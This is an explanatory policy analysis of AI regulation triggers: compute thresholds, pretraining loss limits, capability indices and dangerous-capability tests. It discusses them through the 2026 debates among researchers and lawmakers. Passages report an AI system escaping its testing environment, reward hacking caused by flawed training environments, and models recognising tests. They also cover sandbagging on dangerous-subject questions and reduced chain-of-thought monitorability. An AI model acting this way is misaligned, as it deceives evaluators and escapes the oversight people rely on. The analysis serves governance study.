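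On 5 December 2026, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, the LessWrong user backslashN argued that the figures were bad news for Plan A and for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Under Plan A, supervised developers have to make progress before unmonitored hardware becomes dangerous. backslashN wrote that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, the day when that hardware becomes dangerous seems "actually quite close, and maybe already here".

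Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than the models in the disclosure. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. That puts Fable-level capability in the first row of the table above, years away for anyone with 16 chips but much closer for anyone with 1,000. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next larger model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times his figure for Fable 5.0, which would be consistent with the performance effect.

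Another user, 2001zhaozhao, thought covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. The user argued that training a frontier model takes less compute than people believed, and that algorithmic advances, all of which Plan A would require companies to publish, seem easier to make.

The first reason shortens the remaining time by a fixed amount. Nesov's revised assumptions for the Opus 4 models imply about a quarter of the compute he had previously estimated. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, anyone who relied on the older figure has log 4 / log r fewer years left than they thought. That is about 15 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and seven months if it improves tenfold. The loss matters for a plan meant to last until 2040, but it doesn't show that compute has already stopped pointing to the most dangerous development.

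The second reason would matter more if it were true, because all the remaining time would halve if the compute needed fell tenfold a year instead of threefold. But Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on compute, not a rate of improvement, and its models may be strong partly because they were distilled from larger ones. A covert project would have to obtain a similar model to distill from. The figures are good evidence that the starting point was lower than many people thought, but only weak evidence that the compute needed is falling faster.

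*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that shares some authors with Plan A, proposes a way to begin without an international deal. The American government could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Auditors inside the companies would check how they used their chips. The paper argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The government could limit the share of compute without guessing how many FLOP a dangerous model needs, but as algorithms improved, companies could still develop more capable models each year with the remaining share. The paper therefore recommends that the government measure what the models can do and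 adjust the shares in response.

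## Can the compute threshold be repaired?

Any plan to supervise the leading developers needs a rule for which developers and models it covers. The American states use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which did not cover some frontier models in 2026. Lawmakers could change the threshold or the way compute is counted, but critics already doubted in 2024 that any compute threshold could work.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

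In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon be at the wrong level. She also argued that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Neither the United States nor the EU had justified its number.

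Hooker pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The comparison still supports Hooker's point that compute does not reliably rank models.

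Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds. They said compute only had to identify models for closer examination, and tests would then determine which precautions each model needed. A first filter has to use something that is easy to measure before the model exists, which rules out capability tests and user numbers. They accepted that some precautions could depend on compute alone, if regulators could lift them once a model proved harmless.

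A first filter should err towards selecting too many models. Examiners can correct the mistake of selecting a harmless model with some wasted effort, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses. The American threshold erred the other way in 2026, as McCandlish's disclosure showed, while the European one probably did its job. The state laws also lack most of the second stage that Heim and Koessler had in mind, because the duties they impose follow directly from the compute total and the developer's size.

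Hooker was right to doubt fixed compute thresholds. When she wrote, no released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and little more than two years later developers could train some frontier models with less. Her wider doubt about compute as a signal has held up less well, because Anthropic's strongest models probably did use more than 10^26 FLOP. The evidence from 2026 counts against the 10^26 threshold more than against using compute as a signal.

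### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic had proposed a lower threshold six months before its disclosure. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes a federal law for developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law would require these developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

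In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover most of the models that the state laws miss. On Nesov's revised assumptions, the Opus 4 models used about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would fall below the threshold only if his estimate were more than seven times too high. But some capable models are already just below 10^25. Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6, for example, used at most about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

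The improvement would also be temporary. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, training a model as capable as Opus 4 will take less than 10^25 FLOP within two years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will happen in about ten months. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Hooker's complaint about unexplained numbers applies here too. The framework bases its scope on Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but its section on scope gives no evidence for 10^25 in particular.

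The framework, which predates the attack on Hugging Face, also would not have fixed the problem that the attack exposed. It defines a safety incident much as California does, so OpenAI could probably have argued again that it had nothing to report.

### Would it burden small developers?

David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the draft bill in October. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

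He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models. He argued that smaller companies and independent developers would face costs that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

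It is true that a fairly small company can afford to train at this scale. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, 10^25 FLOP costs

10^25 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million

At 15% of peak speed, the cost is $37 million. A start-up that spent this much would still be far below $1 billion a year in research spending, so Anthropic's framework would not cover it unless the start-up earned more than $500 million a year from AI. Sacks's objection would be a good one against a threshold of 10^25 alone, but it largely fails against the June proposal, and against the October draft if that draft keeps the same size limits.

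His argument about what would happen "eventually" is stronger. The framework adjusts the $500 million limit only for inflation, while AI revenues are growing much faster. A company that earns $60 million from AI today and doubles its revenue every year would pass the limit in about three years. It would then have many of the same duties as Anthropic, which spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in one quarter. It could presumably afford the reports, but they would take a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's.

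The framework is also unclear about companies that adapt somebody else's model. If the original model's compute counts toward their total, a start-up could pass 10^25 FLOP with a few days of fine-tuning, and only its small size would exempt it from the law.

Sacks's factor of 100 fits the largest models and matches Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos. But four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold close to 10^27 would exclude nearly all of them. If Sacks wants a law for true frontier companies, limits on company size would achieve that better than a higher compute threshold.

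### What happens if the threshold keeps falling

The threshold in the table starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year to keep pace with better algorithms, a rate at the slow end of the plausible range. The table assumes that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP today and that this grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024. It also assumes that the price of computation halves every two years.

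| December | Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Largest run compared with the threshold | Existing models whose compute would newly exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | 100 times | Claude Opus 4 models, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4 million | 1,200 times | MiMo-V2.6 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $900,000 | 14,000 times | Gemma 3 27B, Marin's planned model |
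| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 | 170,000 times | Phi-4, Covenant-72B |

By 2029, many university groups could afford a run above the threshold. Smaller developers would also reach it sooner because their own budgets are growing. If a developer quadruples its compute each year while the threshold falls threefold, the gap between them closes by a factor of 12 a year. A developer that now uses a hundredth of the threshold would cross it in

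log 100 / log 12 ≈ 1.9 years

A falling threshold would therefore cover models that were increasingly ordinary for their time, which isn't necessarily a mistake. If better algorithms helped training runs of every size equally, a model just above the threshold in 2029 would be as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP today. But small runs seem to benefit less, so the thresholds in the later rows would probably cover some weaker models.

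Whether such models still deserve attention in 2029 depends on the kind of danger. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a threshold might need to rise instead. Experience may show that models at a certain level pose little risk, or society may become better at coping with attacks. A fixed threshold would also cover a growing number of developers with little funding, making compliance more burdensome and oversight more expensive. These reasons seem stronger for hacking, where defenders can repair their software, than for help with biological weapons.

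A size limit like Anthropic's would spare the small developers in the later rows, but it would also give up the main benefit of lowering the threshold. Most of the models that a falling threshold adds come from developers with modest budgets, and the size limit exempts these developers however dangerous their models are. A legislature that wants to watch the frontier can combine a size limit with a rough compute threshold. If it wants to follow a dangerous capability as it spreads, it has to require something of small developers, though that could be as little as registering the model.

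### Who could change the number, and the bills in Congress

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, a threshold that officials review annually can be out of date by that factor before the next review. If they leave it unchanged for two years, the factor grows to between 9 and 100. Officials who have the power to change a threshold may also not use it. The European Commission has that power but had left its threshold unchanged as of July 2026.

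A legislature could instead write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to guess the rate. After three years, a threshold that falls threefold a year would be 37 times as high as one that falls tenfold a year.

Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. Two of the bills before Congress would make the compute threshold harder to lower.

| Proposal | Compute trigger | How the number could change |
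|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill that gives the Secretary of Energy a role in defining advanced AI | More than 10^26 operations | The Secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress must approve it by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A Commerce Department official can raise it but not lower it, and must review it at least every two years |
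| Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis of its draft bill | More than 10^25 FLOP, for large developers only | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |

The details of the 2025 bill come from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The second row comes from the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. The act's main duties begin with "large" developers, which have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. "Very large" developers have revenues above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion. They also have all the duties of the lower tiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

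The bill requires the official to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account when setting the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the bill does not allow the official to do so. Although the sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that regulators could not extend the law to them, this restriction would prevent the official from correcting the kind of error that occurred with the American threshold in 2026.

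The same bill defines a safety incident much more broadly than California's law does. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, even if nobody is hurt. In a statement released by Congressman Obernolte's office, Congresswoman Erin Houchin, who supports the bill, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A developer would probably have to report such a break-out, but only if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The compute threshold would therefore matter more than it does in California, because it could be the only reason a serious incident went unreported.

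By early December, Congresswoman Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on the powers of the new regulator but does not give a compute trigger for any of them. MONITOR would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies.

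SAFE would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or limit the "inputs" to their development. Compute is an obvious input to limit, so the government might use compute to slow developers as well as to identify them. These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them or members reintroduce them.

### A threshold relative to other models

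Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts itself. Each year it would cover models that rank above a certain percentile of those released, preferably on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A simpler version would cover every model trained with more than a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest current run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of one tenth (10^26 FLOP) would miss the Opus 4 models, but a threshold of one hundredth would cover them.

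A threshold set at one hundredth of the largest training run would keep the number of covered developers fairly small without anyone having to estimate algorithmic progress. But it would rise while the compute needed for existing capabilities fell, so it would miss a dangerous capability as it spread to developers using less compute. If the largest run reached 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2028, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^26. A model as capable as Opus 4 would then take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times less than the threshold, if the compute needed had fallen threefold a year. If it had fallen tenfold a year, the model would take more than 200 times less than the threshold.

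A threshold set relative to the largest training run would also be hard to calculate, because developers keep the compute of their largest models secret. A company planning a run could not tell whether the law would cover its model without knowing how much compute its competitors were using. A single run could also exempt every other developer. If the threshold were one-hundredth of the largest run, a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise it to 10^26.

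A percentile threshold is less sensitive to a single run, but it depends on what regulators count as a model. If they counted 1,000 models a year, the top 1% would be ten models. If they counted every modified version on a platform like Hugging Face, which hosted more than 80,000 versions of Llama alone, the top 1% would be more than 800.

### Using effective compute

A law could set its threshold in effective compute, which adjusts raw FLOP for gains in training efficiency since a reference date. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. With October 2023 as the reference date, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would have an effective compute of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency had improved threefold a year, and about 1.3 × 10^27 if it had improved tenfold a year. A threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP would cover the model only in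 the second case.

If the government published one efficiency gain for everyone, say 30-fold, multiplying each model's compute by 30 would have the same effect as dividing the threshold by 30. Updating that figure as efficiency improved would therefore be equivalent to lowering the threshold over time.

A separate figure for each developer could identify a company whose methods were far ahead of everyone else's. Each company could estimate its gain by comparing its current methods with its old ones, as in Davidson's example. But a company founded last year has no methods from 2023 to compare, and one close to the threshold has a reason to choose a comparison that understates its progress. A regulator could check the result only by repeating some of the training, which would require access to the company's most valuable secrets.

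### Counting more of the computation

Heim and Koessler's case against counting later training has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. The laws in force already count later training, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models still stayed below the American threshold.

Counting a teacher model's compute toward the total for any model distilled from it would make a bigger difference. If Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from Mythos, and Mythos took 10^27 FLOP, the total for Opus 4.8 would be well above 10^26. But the rule would also cover every small model trained on a large one's answers, including models too weak to do much harm. And a developer that distilled a competitor's model would usually not know how much compute the competitor had used.

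Inference raises a different problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model given much more computation when it runs can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. Almost any model can be run this way if somebody pays for it, so a law that counted the most inference a model could use would have roughly the same effect as lowering the training threshold a hundredfold. The law could instead count only the most inference that a developer offers to customers, but that would not work for models with published parameters, because other people decide how much computation to use when running them.

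### Designating models below the threshold

If a dangerous model falls below the first filter of 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission can still designate it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer then has the same duties as one whose model is above the threshold.

Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's parameters, training data and compute, its benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a new assessment once six months have passed since the designation. Designation puts the burden on one named developer at a time and doesn't require anyone to predict how fast algorithms will improve.

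In 2026, a similar power would have let California name the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, without changing the rules for everybody else. Anthropic proposes no such power, so under its framework a company with a dangerous model but modest revenue and spending would stay outside the law until the agency changed the general criteria.

Officials have to find the model before they can use this power. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and the Commission can request it. Developers who publish their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this duty unless the models pose systemic risk. The Commission could still test those models itself, but by then anyone could have downloaded them.

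Designation also lacks the early warning that compute provides, because officials would have to judge a model trained with little compute mainly by what it can do once finished. They would need good tests, and somebody would have to run them before the model spread.

Officials could also use the power to favour or punish particular companies. Anthropic wants procedural and judicial safeguards against "overbroad discretion" even for an agency that only updates the general criteria. The case for such safeguards is stronger when officials can designate a single model, but each appeal or hearing would let the model stay in use longer without being designated.

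## Could measurements of the model itself replace compute as the trigger?

Before officials can designate a dangerous model that falls below a compute threshold, they have to learn what it can do. A law could instead apply to models based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute the developer used. Three measurements could serve as the trigger.

| Measurement | What it captures | When the result is available | What an outsider needs to check it |
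|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | During pretraining and before reinforcement learning | The pretrained model, and text it hasn't trained on |
| Capability index | General ability across many benchmarks | When the model is finished | The finished model at its strongest settings |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Skill at particular harmful tasks | Some time after the model is finished | The finished model without its safeguards, and skilled testers |

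The recent debate has mostly been about using loss as a limit. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models below certain values of loss. Some objections to his proposal are weaker when loss is only a trigger for oversight. Developers then have less reason to distort the measurement, because filing a report is much less of a burden than stopping training.

### Pachocki's common limits

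Better algorithms and better data lower the loss just as more compute does, so a developer with efficient methods can't avoid a loss trigger by using less compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures, Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute. He thinks a developer could keep every training run at or below 10^26 FLOP and stay at the frontier without deliberately slowing its research. The American state laws would then cover none of its models.

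OpenAI has proposed that developers set "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Once they reached the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

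Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test data falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. OpenAI would enter that range in two to three months at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself admits. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A given loss doesn't correspond to any test result that would tell a developer which precautions to take. Loss also doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

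Part of the difficulty in comparing companies comes from tokens. A company that splits text into more tokens gets a lower average loss per token, because each one is easier to predict. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple correction, which works with the total loss over a text. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,190 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700:

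1,190 / 1,300 ≈ 0.92

1,190 / 1,700 = 0.70

The two models predict the passage equally well, but without a correction the second would be at the edge of Pachocki's range and the first far outside it. Dividing both totals by the same number of tokens removes the difference.

Differences in test data are harder to correct for. No outsider can repeat OpenAI's measurement, because the code it tests on is unpublished. Anthropic's losses, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for its strongest internal model, are also in different units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The text would have to be new to every company's models, and the third party would need access to the pretrained models, which the leading companies do not share. Anyone with enough hardware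 can run such tests on published models, as Ivanov did for 19 of them.

Even in a fair comparison, the model with the lower loss may be right less often, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 51% every time always ranks that token first, and its loss is 0.67. A second model gives the correct token 90% on nine tokens out of ten, but on the tenth it gives the correct token only 30% and a wrong token a higher probability. The second model is right less often, yet its loss is 0.22. Real models differ less neatly, so the problem is probably small when losses are far apart.

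### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares his figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with Epoch AI's published scores for the same models.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
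|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The comparison doesn't depend on Anthropic's index, because Epoch AI's scores for these models are within about two points of Anthropic's, and Epoch AI's margins of error for GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap. Ranking the two by training compute would probably have given the same wrong order, since GPT-4.5 was an unusually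 large model.

These examples come from the months when developers first used reinforcement learning on a large scale. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, loss and capability agree much better. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven models, from Fable 5 (a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9) to the internal model of November (0.225 and 186.3). The seven models rank in the same order by loss as by score, except that Opus 5.5 and an internal model from August swap places. Some of this agreement arises only because nearly everything about Anthropic's models improved over those months. Still, a loss trigger would have missed less in 2026 than in 2024.

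Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse with little downside for themselves. They normally shrink their adjustments to the parameters near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also add training goals besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text differ from what the model had learned. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers and employees don't care about the loss itself.

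Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case. A model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, and could still be extremely capable. A milder version would also work. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to a token that made up 1% of the test text, its average loss would rise by nearly

0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14

which is about as much as OpenAI's loss fell between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who looked at the individual tokens would notice at once. The harder cases are those where nobody can say whether the developer is cheating. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at a time, for example, because that works better. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any ability that the company had hidden.

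The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards riskier training. They would start from a smaller pretrained model and make up the difference with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rules for rewarding answers. A flaw in one of them can teach a model to get the reward in ways the developer didn't intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

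Kaplan also offers evidence that stronger pretrained models behave better after later training. Anthropic put four models through its later training at the same time, then scored each for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. From the weakest pretrained model to the strongest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only four models. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

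Lower loss can also reduce safety. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought see less of what it is doing. Kaplan accepts this but points out that the models used for monitoring can also improve, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. Neither side has measured the two risks on the same scale, and a company that reports its own training methods as safer has an obvious interest in the answer.

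### Would a limit on loss help?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They would support it even as it stands if a reasonable third party decided who had complied, though Pachocki doesn't propose such a party.

They worry most that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They accept that nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem in some form. Reserving compute for safety research, for instance, leaves chips that a company could quickly switch back to capability work. They would prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining.

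They also think it plausible that one of today's pretrained models could, with enough further training, become a better AI researcher than any human. It could then help build stronger systems without its developer crossing the limit.

Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among published reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best published models. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Even that may overstate the slowdown, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

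The limit would also have to end at some point. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. He would rather restrict the compute that companies use for AI research.

Most of these objections no longer hold if loss only triggers oversight. Companies would keep using their best methods, so unused methods would not accumulate, and nobody would need to decide when to lift a limit. Loss would still not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but a government could allow for this by setting the trigger to cover more models. A trigger at 0.91 on OpenAI's test would have covered GPT-4o and every later model with about the same loss, including o3. Such a trigger would still miss a weak pretrained model that a developer had improved by distillation, since the developer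 might train it on a stronger model's answers only after the loss had been measured.

### Capability indices

A capability index measures the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. The usual method comes from educational testing. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers collect the results of many models on many benchmarks and look for the values of C, D and a that fit them best. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark. Two models that have none in common can still appear on the same scale if other models connect them.

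Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, set by fixing the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks, on which the best models get nearly everything right, are a problem. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a sharpness of 0.1, a model's expected score rises from 50% to 73% when its capability rises from 130 to 140, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% when its capability rises from 170 to 180. On a test of 500 questions, the second increase is about six more correct answers, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the whole improvement.

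An index that relies on saturated benchmarks can therefore provide little information about the strongest models, which matter most to a regulator. The people who maintain the index have to add harder tests, and refitting the formula can change the scores of older models. If a law set its trigger at 160 points, a model could cross that line without having changed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, which is an advantage of loss over an index.

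The margins of error are also wide for a legal rule. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 on its index, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. The best scores have been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to a figure Ivanov cites, so a six-point range covers more than four months of progress. For the original GPT-4, the range is 18 points.

Despite these weaknesses, a trigger set at a fixed index score would keep covering models at a given level of capability as more developers built them, without anyone having to guess how fast algorithms improve. It would have the same effect as a compute threshold that fell by exactly the right amount each year, and it would cover just as many developers. If a law had set its trigger at the level of the first GPT-4, one model would have met it in March 2023. By the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed 75 others above that level, counting separate versions, from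 ten developers. A legislature would still have to decide whether the smaller developers should have the same duties as the larger ones.

Anyone can test a released model, but the result depends on settings such as how long the model may reason. Many entries in Epoch AI's list specify such settings. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The difference in settings could account for much of the three-point gap, so a law that used an index would have to specify them.

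Kaplan thinks developers would find an index harder to distort than loss. To get a low score, a company would have to sell a worse product or report false results, which an auditor could catch. This argument is convincing for a model with paying customers, but less so for one that a company keeps for its own research, because the company could test that model at weak settings without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic's latest figures included three unreleased internal models, two of which scored higher than anything it sold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could repeat such tests.

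An index would also miss specialised biological tools, which might fail nearly every benchmark in it and still be dangerous.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Of the three measurements, tests for dangerous abilities come closest to what lawmakers worry about. An evaluator gives the model tasks from a hazardous field, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and records how many it completes. Testing is harder in biology, where nobody can responsibly ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works. Evaluators instead use exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and have to judge how much a good result means. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan also wants companies to track how well their models can evade monitoring.

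A trigger based on testing the model needs a threshold, and the result depends heavily on how much effort the evaluator puts into the test. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models managed tasks of about 2 hours on the small token budget and about 14 hours on the large one, so an eight-hour threshold would cover them only if they were tested on the large budget. The law would have to fix the budget, and perhaps raise it as models became able to do longer tasks.

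Developers could distort the results without lying by choosing small testing budgets, giving the model poor tools, or testing a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, and other people may find a way around it. Outside testers therefore need access to the model without its safeguards, and both the model and the hazardous material in the tests need protection. These requirements limit the work to government institutes and a few specialised organisations.

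The model itself may also affect the result. Developers now measure how often their models recognise a test, and Fable 5.2's behaviour is one case where such recognition makes a good result hard to interpret. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training. Awareness alone can spoil a test of behaviour, because a model may act well only while it believes somebody is watching. A test of ability goes wrong only if the model also does worse than it could. Researchers have shown this is possible by training models to fail questions on dangerous subjects while answering others normally. In many of these experiments, a little further training on similar tasks brought the hidden ability back, though it may not always do so.

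A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have had too few tokens, poor tools or a reason to hold back. So tests for dangerous abilities are better grounds for bringing a model under a law than for exempting it. When a developer in Europe uses benchmark results to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the European Commission would be wise to ask how hard the developer tried to get a high score.

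### Can forecasts make up for the late results?

Unlike compute, none of these measurements is available before training starts. Loss is available earliest, because the developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and has the final value before reinforcement learning begins. Index scores and tests for dangerous abilities are most informative at the end of training. By then the developer has a model that an intruder could steal and that its own staff may already be using.

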